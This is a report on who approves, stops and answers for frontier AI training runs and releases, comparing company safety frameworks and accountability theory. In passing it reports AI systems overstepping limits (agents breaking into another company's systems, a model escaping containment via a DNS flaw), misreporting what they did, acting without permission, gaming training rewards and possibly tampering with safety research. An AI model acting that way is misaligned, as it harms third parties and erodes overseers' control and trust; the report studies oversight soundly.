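# Individual accountability for release and training-run decisions at AI developers

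## The decisions, the people who make them, and what accountability means

At an AI developer, individual accountability means that a named person answers for a decision to train, use or release a model. Banks, hospitals, drug makers and airlines have argued for decades over who should approve a risky step and what should happen to that person when it goes wrong. AI developers took up the question later and publish little about how they handle it, so most of the measured evidence comes from those older fields.

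This report covers decisions about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, built by a handful of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The approver is the person who authorizes a training run, internal deployment or release. Stop authority is the power to halt one of these, rather than only recommend that someone else do so. A risk owner is the named person accountable for managing one identified risk, such as criminals using the model to write malware, whether or not that person also gives the final approval.

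### Five approvals in the life of a model

| Decision | What the approver knows | What someone can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Start a large training run | How earlier models and smaller trial runs behaved; nothing yet about this model | Nearly everything except the money and time spent |
| Continue or resume the run | Test results from unfinished versions | The run can stop, but anything the model did through tools during training stays done |
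| Use the model inside the company | Tests on an early version, sometimes brief ones | Staff can lose access; code and data that the model produced may already be in use |
| Release it | Fuller tests on the final version, often with outside testers | Access through the company's servers can end; published copies are out for good |
| Widen access or loosen limits | How a smaller group of users behaved | Access can narrow again; users keep whatever they learned or built |

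Starting a run and resuming one are harder to tell apart than the table suggests. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI wrote that after a few days of internal tests on Astra, a model it was developing, it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability. That is the highest level in its safety framework, the written policy on which risks it tests for and what must be in place before it proceeds. On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest "planned" run was still on hold while smaller runs supplied evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. OpenAI then reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that on 28 August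 it had "restarted" what appears to be the same run. Whether this was a start or a resumption hardly matters, because someone had to approve it in either case.

A training run continues until somebody stops it, so approval to continue may consist only of nobody objecting. OpenAI has reversed that default for one kind of event, a likely breach of a critical security boundary. When its monitoring flags one, an alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

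Written policies have long provided for larger halts. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the three company policies it compared all set conditions for halting development or deployment and called for tests during training as well as before and after deployment. Actual halts are rarer. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI's decision could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk, and noted that in February Anthropic had rolled back its earlier commitment to pause.

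Outsiders see less of the decision to approve a model for internal use than of any other approval, and two cases from 2026 suggest it deserves more scrutiny. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), early signs in training worried the company enough that it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use the model widely, which it had never done before. The model passed and went into internal use on 24 February, six weeks before Anthropic published the card. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), points out that, by Anthropic's own account, the most concerning behaviour emerged only in monitored use after the review. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reported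 a similar case at OpenAI, which paused internal use of a model built to work for long stretches when monitoring revealed behaviour that its pre-deployment tests had missed. The company later restored limited access.

Neither model had been on sale, but a model can do harm before release. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview describes how a model with wide access inside a company could tamper with the company's systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research. In the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into another company's live systems without anyone having released anything. Yet the formal rules can cover less before release. The risk assessment in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to covered models that the company has deployed externally, and only "in some cases" to internal ones.

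Developers can release a model to different degrees. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a paper on structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, distinguishes publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from allowing access only through an API, a connection to the developer's own servers. A developer can close an API or add safeguards to it within hours, but it cannot recall weights that others have copied. Anthropic chose a narrow form of API access for Mythos Preview, offering it only to selected partners and only for cybersecurity work. The company said its safety framework had not required this, so the decision rested on judgement that went beyond the written rules.

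The approver has more evidence at release than at any earlier point. For Astra, this included the results of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber assistance. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did not refuse about one request in twelve, leaving those to other safeguards. The approver must again judge what refusal rate is good enough.

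The approver may also have less freedom to choose by the time of release. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. It argues that earlier decisions, such as which training environments to filter, which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor, make the release inevitable. A scheme that named an accountable person only for the release would single out the person with the most evidence but perhaps the fewest options.

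Widening access comes after all this and can pass almost unnoticed. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cyber functions first to a small group of testers and later to a wider programme for defenders. It also expected the launch safeguards to hinder more legitimate work than it ultimately intended, and planned to keep adjusting them. Loosening a safeguard is itself a small release, but a team can easily do it without thinking of it as an approval.

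### An invented release, and four senses of "accountable"

Suppose the evaluation lead and the security lead at an imaginary company both clear a model for release. The evaluation lead's team tests the model for dangerous capabilities, and the security lead's team protects the model and the systems around it. The approver reads what both leads have sent and releases the model. Each lead held stop authority if their refusal would have blocked the release, and was an adviser if the approver could have gone ahead anyway.

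People would call all three "accountable", and might mean any of four things.

Responsibility for a task comes with the job and is forward-looking. The security lead has it from the start, whether or not anything ever happens.

Answerability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone entitled to ask, even if no penalty follows. The approver has this duty whether the release went well or badly.

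Blame is a judgement that a person did wrong. A job title and a bad outcome are not enough to justify it, because a careful approver can make a reasonable decision that turns out terribly. She would then have a lot to explain, but she may deserve no blame.

Legal liability is what a court or regulator can impose under existing rules. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) places developers of AI systems under product liability, the institutions that deploy them under negligence and the duty of care, and users under contributory negligence. This divides liability between organisations and their customers, but leaves open which of the three people in the example, if any, the law could hold liable.

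The standard scholarly definition ties several of these together. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), writing about European public bodies, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is whoever is entitled to call the actor to account, such as a superior, a parliament, a court or an auditor. The relationship must have three parts: the actor has to explain and justify his conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Scholars have disputed whether the possibility of consequences is essential. Bovens thinks it is, because it separates being held to account from volunteering information, even if no sanction is ever imposed. He defines consequences broadly, to include fines, criminal penalties, a wrecked career, praise, or a veto on what the actor wants to do next.

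Much of what AI developers offer as accountability falls short of this definition. A long public report on a new model is transparency, which Bovens counts as only a precondition of accountability because it does not by itself put the author before a particular forum that can question and judge. Internal paperwork also falls short. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a decision record, written before the act, that states who decided, on what evidence, and who objected. But they concede that a record alone yields only answerability, and that "the name is decoration" if the record can change nothing.

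### Many hands

Suppose the released model causes serious harm. The evaluation lead ran the tests the company's framework required. The security lead guarded against the attacks people had anticipated. The approver relied on two specialists who knew more than she did. All three accounts may be true, in which case nobody seems to have caused the harm.

The political theorist Thompson (1980) argued that so many officials contribute to government decisions, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. He called this the problem of many hands. The problem gets worse over time because, as Bovens points out, people inherit practices they did not design, add a few of their own and leave before the results are known, so that an organisation's conduct grows out of what he calls "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions."

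Bovens sets out four ways for an outside forum to assign accountability for what an organisation does. It can hold the organisation itself to account, without asking who did what. It can call the person at the top to account, who takes the blame for everyone and deals with subordinates privately. It can treat every member as answerable for the whole, which is quick but unfair except in small collegial bodies. Or it can judge each person by what they contributed, as a medical tribunal does with a doctor. Bovens thinks this last approach is morally the most adequate, but it is also the most laborious, because someone has to find out who contributed what. It is harder still to calculate each person's share of the risk from those findings.

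Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues that the individual approach applies more widely than people assume. His test requires that the person's act or omission was a cause of the outcome, though not necessarily the main one, and that the person did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He then goes through the excuses people make in organisations.

The excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is probably the easiest to make in a competitive industry, and it is often factually correct. Thompson replies that if it works for one person, it works for every possible substitute, and then no one is responsible for anything. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present. By this test, an approver is still one of the causes of a release even if a colleague would have signed it.

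Ignorance excuses an approver only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. Not foreseeing that the evaluation team would skip a particular test does not excuse her if she should have known that such lapses were likely, for instance because everyone had strong incentives to finish fast. Officials who say "I had no choice" usually mean that they disliked the options. Thompson borrows Aristotle's example of a sea captain caught in a storm, who still makes a choice when he must either throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship.

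Thompson also advises describing the outcome narrowly. At the imaginary company, somebody may well have cut the testing period from three weeks to one, even though no one person caused "the harm from the model" alone.

### Why name people at all

Thompson accepts fining companies but objects to fining only companies. That approach is simpler, but it treats everyone inside as equally guilty or equally excused, whatever they did. The costs of a fine fall on individuals anyway, and individuals will have to carry out any reform. Individual accountability may also help with prevention. Bovens observes that officials who expect hard questions later tend to adjust what they do beforehand, so an approver who knows she will have to defend a release may ask for an extra week of testing. This mechanism is plausible, but it is not a finding about AI developers. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who want a named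 person on every consequential decision, acknowledge that none of the theories behind their proposals establishes that the proposals will work.

The main argument against individual accountability starts from the observation that large failures come from systems, including schedules, incentives and tests that everyone trusted. Thompson grants much of this. Even after blame is apportioned to every individual as far as possible, he writes, the enormity of the outcome exceeds the sum of what they did. Trying to pin the whole outcome on individuals anyway is likely to produce a scapegoat. In Killoran and Park's account, scapegoating shifts blame onto less culpable or less powerful targets and so shields more powerful people from scrutiny. They are describing the habit of blaming the algorithm, but a company could also blame an evaluation lead three levels below the chief executive. It could then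 sack that person without changing the schedule that shortened the testing.

The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately assigned no individual blame in its 567-page report. One of its co-chairs later explained that if a single paragraph had faulted a senior official, newspapers would have written about nothing else, and that a list of culprits would have broken up the commission. Thompson thinks the decision was understandable but mistaken, because an analysis that leaves out what individuals did is a poor guide for the next people in those jobs. The co-chair and Thompson can both be right, because naming people can distract from the findings about the system, while leaving out what they did can make those findings useless to anyone who has to act on them.

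Thompson proposes that, after a failure, investigators separate structural defects from personal errors, and the organisation then makes particular people answerable for monitoring the structure and correcting it. If they neglect that duty, it is clear who must answer for the neglect, even when many people contributed to the next disaster. Thompson acknowledges that these overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, and that people usually gain inside knowledge by giving up some independence. He also acknowledges that his remedy adds more people to an organisation where responsibility is already spread among too many.

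The scapegoating objection seems strongest when a company picks the name after the event, since it then has every reason to pick someone expendable. The objection is weaker when the name is fixed beforehand and the person is senior, has seen the evidence and can refuse. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly require an approver senior enough for the name to mean something. They would record the name so that committees don't obscure who made a decision, without blaming one person for a whole institution's failure. A company could still appoint someone to take the blame, with the title of approver but no real power to refuse. Outsiders can tell the difference only if they know who holds stop authority.

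## Who approves training runs and releases at the main developers

A developer's safety framework is usually the best public evidence of who has the authority to stop a training run or release. Most frameworks assign release decisions to a senior role or a committee but are vaguer about training runs, although several of the 2026 halts were to training. Company announcements and news reports fill some of the gaps. They also suggest that people other than those named in the framework sometimes make important safety decisions.

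### Release decisions on paper

The table shows how six companies have assigned the release decision in their written policies. Companies revise these policies often, so each row gives the date of the version it describes. That version may differ from the one in force at the end of 2026.

| Company and policy | Who prepares the evidence and advises | Who decides | Who can overrule | How the policy identifies the decider |
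|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, May 2025 | Staff test the model and write a report; other staff and outside experts comment | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, together | Nobody within the approval process; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust hear of the decision first | Two posts |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Staff write reports on capabilities and safeguards; the Safety Advisory Group recommends | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | The board, informed by its Safety and Security Committee | A post, or a delegate |
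| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 | Staff test the model and prepare a response plan or safety case | An "appropriate" governance body, with three internal councils as examples | Not specified | Committees |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Research and product teams assess the remaining risk, with reviewers from other fields as needed | A leadership team | Not specified | A group, without titles |
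| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | Staff assess the model and write a recommendation | The executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Not specified | Posts, or delegates |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Planned risk owners, but no approver |

None of the six policies names a person. This is reasonable because policies are meant to outlast staff, and a title identifies someone as long as outsiders can find out who held it when the decision was made. Delegation is a bigger problem. OpenAI and Microsoft both let the decision-maker delegate the decision, so a reader who knows who runs OpenAI still can't tell who approved a particular model. Google DeepMind's wording is even less specific, because it doesn't state which council would decide.

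Outside raters have reached a similar view of the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The raters found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and that it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

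Companies fell furthest short of their peers' best practice in governance, which covers who decides and who checks. A company that matched the best existing practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, while the median score was 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance may be easier to borrow from other industries than risk analysis, which may need methods that are still being developed. If they are right, the lack of a clear approver is one of the easier faults to fix, because a company can write down who decides without first solving a problem in AI research.

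One of their criteria is whether a company has a dedicated executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75% on this, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. The median was zero, so at least seven of the twelve companies scored nothing. Seven companies scored zero on the involvement of internal auditors.

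An executive risk officer oversees risk across the whole company, while a risk owner is responsible for one area. A company could score well for having a risk officer and still have nobody in charge of cyber risk. In its policy, xAI said it intended to appoint a risk owner for each of several areas, including weapons of mass destruction, cyber risk and loss of control, but it did not identify who would approve a release. Without an approver, each risk owner could manage their own area well while nobody weighed the risks against each other.

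The scores are limited evidence about accountability because Stelling and colleagues rated whether a policy contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. A company might have a clear approver without ever having written it down. Anthropic's 75% is also for a policy the company has since rewritten.

### Anthropic

Anthropic described its approval process in the Responsible Scaling Policy it used from May 2025 until it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Staff first tested a model and wrote a report on whether it had reached a dangerous level of capability. Other staff, and sometimes outside experts, commented on the report. It then went to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for making the policy work. Together they decided whether the evidence was good enough and whether to deploy the model.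 If they decided to deploy it, they had to send their decision, the report and the comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before acting. Anthropic created the trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to elect part of its board.

On paper, this gave the Responsible Scaling Officer the authority to stop training runs and deployments. The officer's duties included approving these decisions, and two people had to make them together, so either could block one by refusing. But the policy had no rule for resolving disagreements between them, and one of them runs the company.

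In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, who took over from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. Kaplan is senior enough for a refusal to count and can judge the evidence himself, but he also helps lead the research whose results he has to assess. Anthropic chose knowledge over independence, a trade-off that Thompson described for people who oversee organisations they know from the inside.

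The board and the trust had a smaller part in individual releases. They learned of a decision before it took effect and could object, but the policy did not require their consent and set no minimum notice. The board's formal power was to approve changes to the policy, after consulting the trust. A board can also dismiss a chief executive, but that is a clumsy way to stop a single release.

### OpenAI

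OpenAI separates advice from decision more sharply. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, staff test a model and report on its capabilities and, if these are dangerous enough, on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior safety staff from across the company, reviews the reports and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a person he designates, whom the framework calls OpenAI Leadership, makes the decision, including whether to accept the risk that remains after the safeguards. The board's Safety and Security Committee can then review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

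The Safety Advisory Group can therefore advise against a decision but cannot block it. An approver who overrides specialists in this way would at least have a specific choice to explain, but only if someone outside the company learned of it.

In May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and described its older Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework adds little about who decides. A model whose remaining risk falls within acceptable levels "may be approved", but that sentence doesn't specify by whom. OpenAI promises to document why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that judgement. For details of who approves a deployment, the new framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework.

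The newer document assigns responsibility for compliance to OpenAI OpCo LLC in California and to OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU, where the Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk. A regulator can learn from it which company to contact, but not who inside the company weighed the evidence.

OpenAI also lists who may propose changes to the newer framework: the Safety Advisory Group, executive leadership and people in several specific roles, including the Head of Safety Systems, the Head of Preparedness and the Chief Information Security Officer. The legal department runs the process. Major changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight", which is a weaker role than Anthropic's board had in approving its policy. OpenAI must publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days.

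The Safety and Security Committee is the main check on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was a member when the company created it in May 2024. That September, OpenAI made it an independent committee without him. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. OpenAI said the committee would have authority to delay a release until its safety concerns were met.

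This is stop authority in the full sense. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Part-time directors still depend on staff to tell them that a decision is coming and what is wrong with it. In November, OpenAI also announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

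In practice, decisions may not follow the organization chart. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reported employees' accounts that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, and that Altman was not closely involved.

The employees spoke anonymously and were describing security rather than release approvals. But security decisions include how tightly to contain a model during testing, and the Hugging Face incident happened because containment failed. If the employees are right, Altman, whom the Preparedness Framework makes responsible for accepting that risk, was not among the people who shaped it most. He could properly delegate the work, but under the framework he would still have to answer for choosing the delegates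 and for knowing what they had decided.

### Training runs

The rules for training runs are newer and less settled than those for releases. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, models with "high" capability needed adequate safeguards before deployment, but only those with "critical" capability also needed them during development. Below the "critical" level, the framework required no safety decision before a run began or continued. Anthropic's 2025 policy went further by requiring the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve training decisions, although it described the steps for deployment more fully.

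This order makes less sense when a model can attack other companies' systems during training or testing than it did when the main danger was customers misusing a finished model. By August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level, and it had become urgent to settle who could stop a training run.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that standard an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it would be hard to reach for AI. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the proposed approval process step by step.

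The training team first prepares the safety case, which covers three kinds of protection. The first is in training, where the team checks the data and repairs environments in which the model could earn rewards by cheating. The second is containment, which means putting layers of security around the model and repeatedly trying to break through them. The third is live monitoring sensitive enough to catch known kinds of misbehaviour. A colleague then writes a report arguing against the safety case, and the team has to respond.

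Senior leaders review the result. They include the head of a research department or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies such as the Safety and Security Committee can see the safety case. The company should have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if someone later discovers a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new security hole.

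One person decides on a release after specialists advise, but under the proposal several people would all have to agree to a training run, and any one of them could stop it by refusing. The head of safety could therefore stop a training run, whereas the Safety Advisory Group can only advise on a release. The published accounts leave open whether Altman, as chief executive, could override the head of safety's veto. If he could, the head of safety's role would still be advisory, though with more influence.

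The proposal also comes closer than the older framework to naming risk owners. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) that senior leaders in charge of a run, including research department heads and research vice presidents, would be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident. OpenAI would consider both in their performance reviews. But the reviewers with a veto also include a research department head or vice president. Unless OpenAI assigns the two roles to different people, a vice president could review the safety case for a run that she is responsible for delivering. That responsibility would give her a strong incentive to make the safety case good, but it could also bias her towards judging it adequate.

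If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the affected run should pause automatically. This guards against a failure that vetoes cannot prevent, in which everyone with authority to stop the run is asleep, busy or waiting for someone else. It also shifts considerable practical power to whoever decides which alerts count as high-priority and who may clear them.

OpenAI was still putting all of this guidance into effect and expected to revise it. The company said it was working on a framework to codify the guidance. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which extends safety reviews across research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI says that these decisions may be reviewed with the Safety Advisory Group and that the Safety and Security Committee oversees them.

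The word "may" leaves the advisory group's role uncertain. The group cannot notice that standards are slipping if it sees only the decisions others choose to send it, rather than every decision. The three stages still improve on a framework that concentrated on release, because they require someone to look at a model before staff start using it widely.

The November rules also changed what a person with stop authority can do. As IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* explains, OpenAI built a system called Control Room that, within 35 seconds of an instruction, can stop research models from producing further output. It works from the computing infrastructure the models run on, so it does not depend on each research team building its own off switch. OpenAI also stopped connecting its frontier-model training environments to the live internet. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*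 (2026) adds that the company now monitors most uses of its models, including all internal uses that involve tools.

A fast switch is useful only if someone is allowed to use it on weak evidence. A false alarm could waste a lot of expensive computing time, and staff who expect to be criticised for one will hesitate. OpenAI has published how fast the switch works. It would be at least as useful to know who may order its use and whether that person needs anyone's agreement.

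### Who decided the halts of 2026

The best-documented decisions of 2026 were halts, and the public record usually attributes them to a company rather than an individual. OpenAI announced its two-week training pause in August and the hold on its largest planned run as company decisions. On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a flaw in the settings for DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and gained limited internet access. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, but does not identify any individual who gave the order.

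More is known about who explained OpenAI's decision, made public on 28 September, not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, traced the decision to concerns that researchers had raised in internal tests. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to push ahead with a task without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

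Jain gave the reasons for the decision, which is part of answerability, but explaining a decision doesn't show that she made it. Altman told CNBC that the company was not shipping the model because it would not have been good for users, and he treated this as a normal part of business. By his account, this was a product decision, and the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee need not have been involved. The researchers may have had the most influence without any formal power to stop the release.

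Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, personally announced on 30 November that the company would delay the start of pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its latest model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. He called six weeks "substantial" in an industry where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

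IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that Anthropic had also postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards, and had limited internal use of another while testing continued. Smaller research projects continued. The company planned to try out a 14-day wait after training a model that advances its capabilities, so that researchers could examine the model before the company used it to help develop more powerful successors.

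ABC News names only Amodei in connection with the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay that announced it, Amodei writes that Anthropic believes safe AI is possible, but "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". "We" could mean Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the whole board, or Amodei after some conversations with colleagues. Anthropic had gone public eleven days earlier, so it would be surprising if the board had not discussed delaying the next model, but it may not have approved the delay.

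Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presented Anthropic's voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. The January decision will therefore be more revealing than the November one, because someone will have to decide whether the progress is enough to let the run begin. Amodei wants the law to require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and to let regulators block either step.

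These halts reveal less about approval than they seem to, because a framework sets out who must agree before a company goes ahead, and nobody needs permission under it to be more cautious than it requires. A chief executive can delay a run, or a product team can decline to ship a disappointing model, without testing anyone's veto. Restarts are better evidence because they require approval. OpenAI gave a date for restarting its held run in August and the length of the September halt, but apparently did not name who approved either restart.

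### When the holder of a post leaves

A duty assigned to a post survives when the person holding it leaves, but the people responsible can still change quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI reorganised its safety leadership, and Johannes Heidecke, the Head of Safety Systems, was to leave at the end of the month. Two months earlier, OpenAI had listed his post among those that may propose changes to its Frontier Governance Framework.

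The reorganisation combined research and safety under Mia Glaese as Vice President of Research and Safety. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, from aidatumpoint's personal newsletter, reports that the safety teams answer to Glaese and she answers to Mark Chen, the chief research officer. It quotes Chen's memo to staff, in which he said that demands on safety were increasing because "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and release cycles had become much shorter. It also counts Heidecke as the fifth or sixth senior safety leader to leave OpenAI in two years, depending on who is included.

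By late September Jain was speaking publicly as head of safety systems, so the post had survived with a new holder, but the structure around it had changed. The September guidelines would give the head of safety a veto over training runs. If the reporting lines were still those of July, the head of safety reported to a vice president who was also responsible for research and who reported to the chief research officer. If Glaese also sat on the review as the research vice president, two of the vetoes would belong to her and someone who reports to her. The head of safety could still block a run that Glaese wanted, but would be going against their own boss.

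A reasonable argument for the merger is that safety staff who work inside research can change how a team trains a model, whereas a separate department may see the model only when it is nearly finished and everyone is waiting to release it. Glaese could also move people from research to safety without negotiating with another executive. But conflicts between speed and caution may be settled inside her department, before they reach anyone who could serve as an independent check. An outside reader of the framework would see the same job title before and after the merger.

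Turnover is a bigger problem when it happens during a model's development. The Hugging Face incident took place in July, while OpenAI was reorganising, and the company's warning about Astra's hacking ability came on 7 August, a week after Heidecke's planned departure. Whoever was in charge of safety systems by then was advising on a model whose development had begun under someone else. That person could fairly say that the training environments and tests were chosen by others, and Heidecke could say that he had left before the results came in.

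The people who prepare the evidence leave too. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI publishes with its models, has left the company. An approver who relies on such reports loses the person who knew which doubts had been left out and why. A successor may need months to learn which of the old tests to trust.

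## Recording an approval, objecting to it, and reconstructing it after an incident

Someone who takes over a safety post while a model is in development inherits the test results, but often not the arguments people had about them. A decision record written before an approval takes effect would preserve both. It would also help investigators, who otherwise have to work out months later what the approver knew and who could have stopped her. Rosenbacke and colleagues published a detailed proposal for such a record in October 2026. Three of them disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

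### What the record contains

Under the proposal, the company records five things in order: who supplied the evidence; who challenged the decision before it took effect, and what they said; who made the decision; whether anyone could still halt or reverse the approved step; and, added later, what happened. The challenge should come from someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on approval, and the record has to show whether the approver accepted, overrode or ignored it.

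The full record would go to a supervisor. In this scheme, the supervisor is an independent team inside each developer, paid from a shared industry fund and able to halt certain steps. The public would get a summary stating that the record exists, who owned the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. The evidence and the objectors' names would stay with the supervisor, so that a junior employee could object without being punished for it. If an approver overrode a warning, her name would be made public. A company could withhold more for a stated reason and period, but it could not hide that the record exists.

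No developer seems to have such a supervisor yet, so Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that companies start by publishing summaries on their own. In the meantime, the objector's employer would hold her name, and it is the party most able to punish her. Even a supervisor could not easily hide her name from the approver, who has to answer the objection and will usually know which tester wrote it. Leaving her name out of the summary protects her from journalists and angry customers, but she needs some other protection from her boss.

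A separate standard applies to a company's public statements about who can stop a model and who answers for approving it. For these statements to be checkable, the company must identify a person with defined authority, rather than a committee or a job title. It must also give the date the arrangement took or will take effect, and a number an outsider could measure, such as how many decisions staff challenged. Finally, it must describe a stop that someone has used, or has tested under independent observation, or admit that there has been none.

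OpenAI's halts in the autumn of 2026 came close to this because someone had actually used the power to stop, but outsiders did not learn who.

A company could meet the whole standard and still reveal little. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn against treating the number of stops as a score, because many stops can mean either alert supervisors or careless earlier work. They prefer to count the decisions that changed after a challenge. This is a better measure, though a company could inflate it by recording trivial changes.

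### A record for the invented release

A record of the imaginary company's release might look like this.

| Stage | Entry | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The evaluation lead reports one week of tests for dangerous capabilities. Nobody has yet tried tasks that last longer than a day. The security lead reports no serious unfixed weaknesses. | The supervisor |
| Challenge | Two days before the decision, a tester asks for two more weeks to try longer tasks. The approver refuses in writing, but caps customers' tasks at four hours until someone has run those tests. | The public learns that someone objected and the approver overrode it; the supervisor also sees the name and the argument |
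| Decision | Helen Marsh, chief product officer, approves release through the API on 3 March. She had the power to refuse. | The public |
| Stopping and undoing | The security lead can close the API within an hour and last practised this in January. Nobody can take back what customers have already produced. | The supervisor |
| Aftermath, added in June | The longer tests show that the model sometimes deletes files that users wanted to keep. The cap stays. | The public |

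Suppose a customer strings many four-hour tasks together into a week's work, and on the fifth day the model wrecks a database. With the record, a reviewer can see that the tester had warned about long tasks, and Marsh can show that she took a precaution. They may still disagree about whether she should have foreseen that customers would get around the cap. Without the record, they would first have to argue about whether anyone had warned her.

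### Judging the decision rather than the result

When a decision ends in serious harm, or there are credible signs that the process failed, Rosenbacke and colleagues want a public review that identifies the approver. The reviewers would judge the decision rather than its outcome, asking whether the people concerned disclosed the evidence and stated the uncertainty, whether someone answered warnings in writing, and whether critics went unpunished. An approver who meets all of these conditions would have a defence even if the result was terrible.

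People find it hard to ignore results when they judge a decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave students descriptions of other people's risky decisions, some of them medical, along with everything the decision-maker had known. The students rated the thinking as better when things had turned out well, even though those who were asked thought outcomes should not count. Recording what an approver knew cannot remove this bias, but it means reviewers don't have to guess what the approver knew. But if only harm or visible failure prompts a review, reviewers will miss most reckless approvals that happen to turn out well.

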